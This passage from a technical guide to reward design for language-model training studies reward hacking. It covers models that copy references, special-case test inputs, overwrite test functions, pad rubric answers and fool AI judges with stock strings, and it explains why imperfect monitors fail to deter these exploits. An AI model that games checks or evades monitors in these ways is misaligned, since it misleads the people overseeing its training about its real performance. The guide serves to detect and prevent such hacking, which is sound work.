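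Gupta and Joshi report such a shift in a checker that worked without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They add that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, so those rates may understate the errors that training would uncover.

### Checks that rest on different evidence

It also matters whether a signal tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly reject correct answers in unexpected formats, while tests and AI judges more often accept wrong ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Requiring answers to pass both would be worse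 than using the rule-based checker alone, because it would reject more correct answers (between 16.2% and 26.6%) without accepting fewer wrong ones.

In bug repair, a corroborating signal usually needs to catch wrong patches that pass the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker found such a patch for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A second similarity measure wouldn't help much against a near-copy such as patch B, and a judge that compares the patch with the reference fix may miss the same small difference. Running both the reference fix and the new patch on many random inputs compares their behaviour instead, so it could catch the boundary error.

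Extra tests can also be wrong. When a language model wrote additional tests for repair tasks, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference patch. Before using new tests as a gate, a designer can at least run them on the reference patch.

Limiting the information a checker is given can also prevent errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. To check a time read from a clock, for example, a second model extracts the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The second model isn't given the correct time, so it can't copy that into its result. It isn't given the image either, because it might read the clock itself, and a response that never stated the time could then receive credit.

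Across three training sets, the full method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with checking only the final answer. Those gains come from the whole method, and Yu, Wang and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose a judge scores three of the patches on four criteria, three of them about correctness and one about layout. The upper part of the table shows the scores, and the lower part shows the reward under five rules.

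| | A (works) | B (fails) | C (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary case handled | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Other cases unchanged | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| No new errors | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Layout fits the project | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Mean** | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| **Minimum** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Product** | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| **Mean with a veto** | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| **All-must-hold groups** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

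The mean ranks B first, because its scores on three easy criteria make up for its score on the one that matters. The minimum ranks C first, because A's lowest score is for layout. The product, which is equivalent to the log-sigmoid sum, ranks A first, but B would overtake it if A's layout score fell below 0.2.

A veto sets the reward to zero when a chosen criterion fails, here when the boundary score is below 0.5. It works well if the designer knows which criterion is critical and the judge scores it reliably. The last rule puts the three correctness criteria in one group worth 0.75 and layout in another worth 0.25. A group adds to the reward only if all its scores are at least 0.5. Under this rule, A gets nothing for layout but still ranks first.

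Taking the minimum works better when several scores estimate the same quantity, because a low score then suggests that the others are too high. Ensembles of reward models were based on this idea.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They compared three ways to combine the five scores:

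- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

Suppose an exploit scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 with five models, while an honest answer scores 1.8 with all five. The exploit has the higher mean (2 against 1.8) but the lower minimum (1 against 1.8). The third rule, the mean minus λ times the variance, also ranks the honest answer higher when λ is 0.5, because the exploit gets 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and the honest answer still gets 1.8. But if the exploit scores 6 with all five models, it gets 6 under all three rules and beats the honest answer.

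Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model to measure true quality. In some experiments, they made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. When they sampled many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, ensembles trained on the noisy labels raised final quality by up to about 75% over single reward models trained on the same labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

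In PPO training, the two cautious rules reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it without visibly lowering quality. With a single reward model, prevention required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance.

Later work found the same limit as the last part of the toy example. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *CARE*'s review of the field that reward models trained on the same data share systematic errors on unfamiliar outputs, which an ensemble alone can't correct. They cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Different random starts produce some disagreement, but all five models still learn from the same examples.

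### What an inaccurate monitor costs

A monitor is a program or model that looks for signs of reward hacking. Training can penalise the outputs it flags or leave them out of the update. A 2025 benchmark of interventions measured the harm caused by the monitor's mistakes.

The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole: the model could replace the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it did so in about 79% of its answers during evaluation. A perfect monitor stopped the hacking almost completely, and the resulting model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

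The experimenters then simulated accuracies of 90% and 70% by flipping some of the monitor's verdicts. Across all the monitors, the model solved fewer problems when the monitor was less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and coding performance was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for omitting flagged outputs. A false alarm on working code either penalises all of its tokens or wastes the example. At equal accuracy, omission reduced coding performance slightly less than penalties did, by 2.3%. But it protected less well against hacking, which spread beyond 20% in four runs with omission and in only one with penalties.

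The rewards show why a monitor with 90% accuracy could fail. Correct code earned 3 points, correct format earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. A caught exploit therefore earned 0.5, and an undetected one earned 3.5. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits, the average is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer, so the model still has an incentive to use the exploit. To remove that incentive, the penalty would have to exceed 3 divided by the catch rate, which is 3.33 at 90% and 4.29 at 70%. Correct answers that the monitor wrongly flags would also receive this larger penalty.

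Accuracy alone didn't determine how well a monitor protected against hacking. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations was only 80% accurate during training, yet hacking stayed at 0% when it was used as a penalty. With a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, hacking averaged 15% because one of the three runs failed. An AI judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection, but significantly reduced coding performance.

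In runs where hacking took hold, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. In one such run, the model's answers grew much longer, and the AI judge was less accurate on long answers. With so few runs this is only suggestive, but it fits the expectation that training pushes the model toward outputs the monitor misjudges.

### Rubrics and compensation

A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging an answer, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is therefore a composite reward with many terms, sometimes thirty or more.

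*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how far easy criteria make up for a missed critical one in medical advice. The study trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics and tracked two scores, both assigned by an AI judge from outside the training loop. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

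Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two AI judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons.

The incentive was visible before training. In the untrained model's answers, mentioning one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by an average of 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. If the two effects are additive, a model gains 6.4 points by dropping the advice and mentioning another item.

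The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a medical consultation. Each group earns its reward only if all its criteria are met and its failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", does not apply.

Giving credit for a group of criteria only when all of them hold shifts the incentive toward the hardest one. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets independently with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. In a plain sum, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 of the group's weight to the expected reward. If all three must hold, raising the lowest probability by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081, while raising one of the others by 0.1 adds only 0.018.

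| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, all-must-hold groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In averages over three runs, shorter answers and different weights hardly changed appropriateness, but grouping the same criteria without rewording them raised it by 8.9 points. A judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group. The strict all-must-hold rule is therefore not essential. All these versions helped because they did not reward each criterion separately.

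Using a single group for everything also kept appropriateness at 36.9, but about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers then had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten criteria.

ProRubric recovers less than 40% of the loss in medicine, and the model trained with it still scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds its group scores together, so extra material that satisfies another group still raises the reward.

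### Three outside judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose verdicts did not affect training, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

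Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or credited a related topic instead of the specific claim. The study doesn't measure how often the two judges make these errors on the same answers. If they usually do, requiring both to accept an answer would catch few errors that the strong judge misses. The outside judges may make these errors too, in which case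 the true error rates are higher.

Better judging left some problems unsolved. In medicine, three outside judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Completeness had improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% depended on correctness or the absence of a fault. The judges using the rubric all worked from the same incomplete list of criteria, so none of them could make up for what it omitted.

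Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to these gaps, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of it to adding up the criteria. The two explanations are compatible, since grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss and missing criteria could explain much of the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per setting, but the medical pattern with the weak judge also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

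### Adding veto criteria during training

*CARE* adds missing criteria as the model finds exploits. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a good answer, called an anchor, to each prompt. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with the anchor. If the model's answer meets a criterion only through a loophole, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. For instance, when a user asked for a sports broadcast script, the model returned Python code, which met the criterion "is a script". The judge then added that the script must be a broadcast, not a program.

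The reward is the share of criteria met, multiplied by zero if the answer breaks any prohibition:

reward = share of criteria met × v₁ × v₂ × …

Each v is 1 if the answer obeys that prohibition and 0 if it doesn't. If no exploit appears, the judge looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a sharper criterion. The anchor helps improve the criteria, but the model gets no reward for resembling it, which avoids the main weakness of a text-similarity reward.

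To test the veto, Li, Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only the part of *CARE* that repairs loopholes, then scored it on InfoBench, a benchmark for following instructions.

| Reward | InfoBench |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 |
| Prohibitions as a veto | 82.9 |
| Prohibitions averaged with the other criteria | 80.8 |
| Prohibitions as a veto, written without an anchor | 77.4 |

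The veto did better than averaging, which let the model offset a violation with higher scores elsewhere. But a veto also makes a badly written prohibition more harmful. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when the judge had an anchor and 67.1% when it didn't. Without anchors, the method scored lower than the fixed rubric it was meant to improve.

Adding vetoes can also increase the share of good answers that wrongly get zero reward. If ten independent vetoes each wrongly reject 2% of good answers, together they reject about 18%.

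### Removing criteria at random

A shortcut that satisfies a fixed criterion earns reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the rubric each time a prompt comes up. It scores all the answers to that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score answers to separate questions every 20 steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the full medical rubric, the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising and reached 72%, but the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The table shows the average scores from Sonnet late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

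| Criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Peak medical scores during training were almost the same with and without dropout. As with PAR, the main benefit is a slower decline. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse in medicine than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers scored 27.0 in medicine, also below the ordinary rubric. Each of these settings had only one run.

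Dropout is less effective when several criteria reward the same behaviour. With three near-copies and a removal rate of 50%, all three disappear together 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the shortcut. Yang, Guo and colleagues group criteria with similar wording and remove each group as a unit, so all three disappear half the time. Removing whole groups worked better than ordinary dropout in both subjects at every model size.

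They suggest, only as an intuition, that dropout slows the learning of narrow exploits by adding noise to advantages that depend on a single criterion. Before group normalisation, dropout changes only the scale of the average advantage, so it doesn't correct an exploit that satisfies most of the rubric.

### When equal weights have unequal effects

Some judges give each criterion a continuous score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between the judge's average score when an answer meets it and when it doesn't. If two equally weighted criteria have gains of 20 and 5, the first has four times the effect on the reward.

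Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B as the judge, on a dataset with known correct verdicts. The share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, even though the researchers calculated the gains from the correct verdicts. Dividing by the gain also divides the judge's random error. If both criteria above have errors of about 5 points, the errors become 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second. The second criterion, which is less reliable, then adds four times as much noise as the first. Normalising each term separately causes the same problem when a term is nearly constant.

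Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each group of answers, they sort all the scores, split them into a low and a high cluster, and take the median of each. They then clip every score to the range between the two medians. This puts the same limit on how much each criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers.

Correct rankings rose to 77.22%. The researchers then trained a model on writing tasks with a stronger judge. On a benchmark scored from 10 to 100, the untrained model averaged 43.32 over three runs, the model trained on raw scores 45.83, and the one trained on limited scores 52.24. A separate scoring model marked the answers. The method limits the damage from one extreme error, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes across many criteria at once.

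### Terms that check each other

Two terms can also protect each other if exploiting one lowers the other. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, use this in image captioning. An AI judge splits a caption into individual claims and calculates

precision = correct and useful claims / all claims in the caption

coverage = reference facts mentioned / all reference facts

As in the critique-writing example, padding with doubtful claims can raise coverage but lowers precision. Saying very little does the opposite. A caption that makes only three claims, all correct, and matches three of ten reference facts has a precision of 1 but a coverage of 0.3. A third term scores clarity, fluency and coherence, but it adds to the reward only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference.

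The table shows what happened when Ye and colleagues removed one part at a time while training a 3-billion-parameter model. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, and CapArena measures preference in comparisons with other captions.

| Version | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full reward | 52.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | −13.8 | 163 |
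| Without coverage | 51.8 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without language quality | 53.4 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without the usefulness rule | 39.2 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Terms added before normalising | 38.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

The precision and language quality terms provided much of the check on the captions. Without the language quality term, captions nearly doubled in length and scored slightly better on facts but much worse in comparisons. The usefulness rule counts a claim only if a person could point to what it describes in the image. Without this rule, the model filled its captions with vague remarks about mood and composition.

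Removing the coverage term did little harm. The drop of 7.3 points on CapArena may not be meaningful, because another comparison in the paper gives −19.0 for what appears to be the same full reward. The length limits may have partly made up for the missing term. When Ye and colleagues dropped the minimum length but kept the coverage term, captions shrank to an average of 80 and DCScore fell to 39.4, so coverage alone did not keep the model from writing too little.

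Reference quality also mattered. With older, weaker reference captions, DCScore fell to 46.8, below the 51.8 the model reached with no coverage term.

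## Testing the reward before and during training

Before training, a designer can test the whole reward the way they would test a similarity score, by scoring deliberately bad outputs alongside correct ones that don't resemble the reference. If a bad output scores higher than a correct one, the reward has to change. Verma recommends a similar test with good, bad and near-miss cases, because a faulty reward and a model that isn't learning look the same on a loss curve.

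### Bad outputs for the bug-repair reward

Suppose the model returns the edited code in full, so S has a value even when the model changes nothing. The table shows the scores of eight outputs under the plain sum 0.4 T + 0.6 S, the same sum with similarity capped at 0.5, and the partial gate. The gate caps similarity at 0.6 if the output edits the faulty function and at 0.3 otherwise.

| Output | T | S | Edits the faulty function | Plain sum | Cap | Partial gate |
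|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, correct but unlike the reference | 1 | 0.20 | yes | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Patch B, right format but wrong | 0 | 0.95 | no | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Code returned unchanged | 0 | 0.90 | no | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Harmless line added | 0 | 0.88 | yes | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Prompt copied | 0 | 0.60 | no | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Stock text | 0 | 0.10 | no | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
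| Empty | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Special case for the test inputs | 1 | 0.85 | yes | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The plain sum ranks patch B, the unchanged code and the harmless line above the working fix. The cap and the gate satisfy the ordering rule, so they rank all three below the fix.

All three rewards fail on the last row. That patch checks for the test inputs and returns the expected values, but leaves the bug in place for every other input. Because it changes little else, it also gets most of the similarity reward. Adjusting the similarity term can't solve this. The designer has to also run the tests on other inputs, so that T drops to 0 and the patch scores 0.51, 0.30 and 0.36 under the three rewards.

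The ranking of failed patches also matters, because it is all the model can learn from when every patch in a group fails. Patch C, a real attempt in the right function, scores 0.48 under the plain sum, less than the unchanged code. Under the cap, the two tie. The gate ranks C above the unchanged code but level with the harmless line, so a designer who chooses the gate should check the training outputs for harmless lines.

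### Choosing what to test

A checker's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how it handles bad ones. Yu and colleagues tested their image-question checker on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 bad ones, 250 of each of four kinds. They compared the full method with versions that gave the checker extra information or removed the program that compares values. The table shows percentages, and the last three columns give the rate at which each version wrongly gave credit.

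| Version | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Checker sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Checker sees the correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No comparison program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The version without the program was the most accurate on ordinary responses and among the worst on bad ones. The differences are small for a test of this size, but they all favour the full method. Irrelevant responses, the fourth kind, rarely fooled any version.

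If the reward uses an AI judge, the exact wording of the stock text matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols and phrases that introduce reasoning fooled the judge Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) audits judges on exact strings instead of types of string, because the error rate for one string can differ from the average for its type by up to 67 points.

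Near misses are harder tests than obvious nonsense. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examines the checkers in two benchmarks for software agents. It pairs a task's checker with a correct run of another task that differs in one detail, such as the amount or recipient of a payment. There are 118 such pairs. The checkers also rejected all 2,571 pairings of less similar tasks, but that is weaker evidence, because almost any checker can catch an unrelated run.

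The study also tested correct runs with one action repeated. In six cases, the altered run passed the same tests as the original, so it would earn full reward under three published formulas that use only test results. The equivalent test for bug repair is to score a correct patch that also does something unwanted, such as deleting a file the tests never open.

### What to record during training

Besides each term's average and variance share, the training log should include the share of all-fail groups, output length, and how often the model returns empty or unchanged code. Verma also suggests saving the full outputs with the reward code's version number, so that a designer who changes the reward can rescore old outputs.

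None of these numbers replaces a held-out measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves developers usually watch, the reward and the model's distance from its original version, can both look normal while quality falls. Only a separate evaluation reveals the decline, and teams often skip it or run it only on the finished model. For bug repair, the held-out measure could be the pass rate on bugs kept out of training, using tests that the reward doesn't run.

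A designer should also read samples of the highest-scoring outputs at every check, since an exploit is likely to appear there first. If 10% of these outputs use an exploit, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, a similar chance requires a sample of about 300. AI models can help read samples this large. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in one study. In another, showing a detector ten coding runs together raised its F-score from 0.45 to 0.63, but it still did poorly on exploits classed as semantic, with scores between 0 and 0.4.

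### Rewarding format alone

A small 2026 experiment shows that a shaping term can rise quickly while task performance falls. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 100 school mathematics problems. One run rewarded only the required format, with the final answer inside tags. A second rewarded only correct answers, and a third weighted correctness at 0.7 and format at 0.3. The table shows scores on separate problems before and after 100 training steps.

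| Reward | Correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct answer only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When the reward scored only format, a well-formatted guess earned as much as a well-formatted solution. After only 20 steps, the format score had reached 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. The third run suggests that the format term does no harm when a correct answer earns more.

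Another run shows why the held-out measure shouldn't share code with the reward. The reward counted an answer as correct only if the right number was inside the tags, and by that measure accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270. A second measure, which took the last number in each response as the answer whether or not it was tagged, showed accuracy rising only from 0.265 to 0.282. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model using the tags more often, in 89% of responses after training compared with 42% before.

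These are single runs of a very small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But the drop of about 20 points with the format reward is too large to be chance variation among 50 test problems.

### Rules for stopping a run

The warning sign is a shaping term that keeps rising while the held-out measure is flat or falling, which means the model is gaining reward without getting better at the task. Verma's search agent showed this pattern before it collapsed. The right response depends on whether the held-out measure is flat or falling.

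| Similarity | Held-out pass rate | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The term may be helping | Continue |
| Rising | Flat | Delayed improvement or early reward hacking | Read samples and wait for a fixed period |
| Rising | Falling | Reward hacking | Stop and examine the reward |
| Flat | Flat, with nearly all groups failing | Too little signal from the tests | Use easier bugs or worked examples |

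In Verma's runs, scores trailed real improvement by about 50 to 100 steps, and Verma advises against ending a run over a shorter flat period. The delay will differ elsewhere. Waiting that long would be a mistake when the measure is falling, because the format-only model lost most of its accuracy in 20 steps, and the main Dark Room agent went from its first decline to zero success in about 40.

It is best to write the stopping rule before training, because a promising reward curve can make people reluctant to stop. For example, the team could check 500 held-out bugs every 20 steps and stop if the pass rate is more than 6 points below its best value at two checks in a row. Requiring two checks reduces false alarms. The team would then go back to the last good checkpoint, since Wang's attempt to rescue a collapsed agent failed. A rule like the Dark Room alarm can give an earlier warning, but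 its thresholds need to be calibrated on failed runs.

Monitoring measures can also become less reliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that measures used for early stopping or as penalties come under optimisation pressure. Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The final result should therefore be measured on a second set of bugs that was not used in any decision.

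### How large the held-out test must be

If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

It is widest at an accuracy of 50%:

| Questions | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| 36 | 16.3 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |

Verma chose checkpoints using tests of about 36 questions. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on the small trivia test but 55.6% on a 500-question version. The other small-test scores were equally uncertain, so the ranking of checkpoints with similar scores was largely luck.

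The difference between two checkpoints' pass rates has a wider margin, 6.2 points if each checkpoint is tested on its own set of 500 questions. Testing both on the same questions usually narrows the margin, because only questions that one checkpoint passes and the other fails affect the difference. Suppose that, on the same 500 questions, a later checkpoint fixes 20 bugs that an earlier one missed but misses 45 that the earlier one fixed. The pass rate has fallen by 5 points, with a margin of 3.1, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

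Lower pass rates require larger test sets. At a pass rate of 2%, a set of 500 bugs yields about ten fixes, and a drop to five could easily be due to chance. If each checkpoint is tested on a separate set of bugs, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take more than 1,100 bugs per checkpoint.

### Repeated runs and removed terms

A large test measures one trained model precisely, but another run with different random choices may end up somewhere else. The number of runs needed to compare two rewards depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the difference to detect, Δ:

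runs per reward ≈ 7.85 × 2σ² / Δ²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the σ of 5 points that Verma reports, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per reward, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes 99. By this standard, many of the small gains in published comparisons of reward designs are uncertain.

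A collapse is easy to recognise, but it may not happen in every run. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. At that rate, a single run has a 50% chance of not collapsing, and there is a 12.5% chance that none of three runs collapses.

Removing one reward term at a time shows which terms training depends on. Everything else should stay the same, including the data, the number of steps and the length limit. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so removing a term also rescales the others. A second control separates this rescaling from the loss of the term's information by shuffling the similarity scores among the patches in each group, which preserves the scores' spread but removes their information. If two terms reward nearly the same behaviour, removing either one alone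 may change little, so the designer should also try removing both.

Training once on random rewards is also worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains didn't carry over to Llama or OLMo models. A designer who tests only one family of models could credit a reward term with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced.

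### When early checks stop being valid

The scores in the table of bad outputs stay valid as long as the reward code doesn't change, but the meaning of a check that uses the model's latest outputs can change during training. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) analyses a checker that covers only one of two conditions for success. An example would be a checker that tests whether a patch edits the faulty function, when success also requires the edit to work.

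A team might evaluate this checker by how well it separates successful patches from failed ones. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that the checker scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If q is the share of failures that already meet the checker's condition, then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the AUC against failures that break the checker's condition, and A_cross is the AUC against failures that meet it. A checker that perfectly detects whether a patch edits the right function has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between patches that all edit the right function. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that edit the right function. If q rises from 30% at the start of training to 96% later, the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.52,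 even though the checker is still perfect.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on school mathematics problems, using a checker for answer format. Training raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 42% to 98% and the success rate from 30% to 65%. The checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, but it still recognised badly formatted failures with 99.5% accuracy.

The measure can also rank a worse checker higher. In an engine-design task, it ranked an imperfect checker (0.532) above a perfect one (0.515) because the imperfect checker's scores contained a little information about the other condition.

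Retraining a checker because its AUC has fallen can then make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on heart-signal processing programs that had to stay within time and memory limits. The original checkers detected violations perfectly. The table shows their AUC on that task after retraining, with a small neural network first and a set of decision trees second.

| Data for retraining | Programs from Llama | Programs from Phi |
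|---|---|---|
| New outputs, labelled by overall success | 0.883 / 0.567 | 0.908 / 0.519 |
| New outputs, labelled by the limits | 0.999 / 0.765 | 0.994 / 1.000 |
| The same, plus outputs from before training | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Correct labels were not always enough, because the improved models rarely broke the limits and so provided few examples of violations. Adding outputs from the original models restored those examples.

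For bug repair, a team should save failed patches from the untrained model, label the condition that each one breaks, and rescore them at every check. Collecting such examples later takes a lot of labelling. At a q of 0.96, only 4% of failures break the condition, so a team would have to label about 2,500 failures to find 100 that do. The retraining experiments used small checkers and models trained on fixed data, so they don't measure how much damage retraining would do during live reinforcement learning.

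### Exploits nobody tried

Training samples far more outputs than any test beforehand. If the starting model produces an exploit once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing it. A training run of 500 steps with 1,024 outputs each would produce it about 51 times even if it never became more common, and the reward can reinforce it each time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* proposes using the judge's error rate on each exploit and how often the starting model produces it to predict which exploits will spread. This method can only rank exploits that someone has already listed.

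Short trial runs can miss exploits that take longer to appear. Gupta and Joshi summarise results from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which planted eight biases in AI judges. Models never exploited two of them and began exploiting the others after 68 to 478 steps, so a 50-step trial would have missed all six.

A judge can still be exploited after its known exploits are fixed. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained judges to reject strings that had fooled them. This prevented the earlier collapses, but another search found new strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

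The held-out measure can miss the same errors as the reward. When experimenters trained models against reasoning judges, the models learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge used to measure true quality. If neither the reward nor the held-out tests cover the boundary case in the bug-repair example, patch B passes both and every curve in the log looks normal. Comparing the patch with the reference fix on random inputs could still reveal the error, as could having a programmer read the patch.
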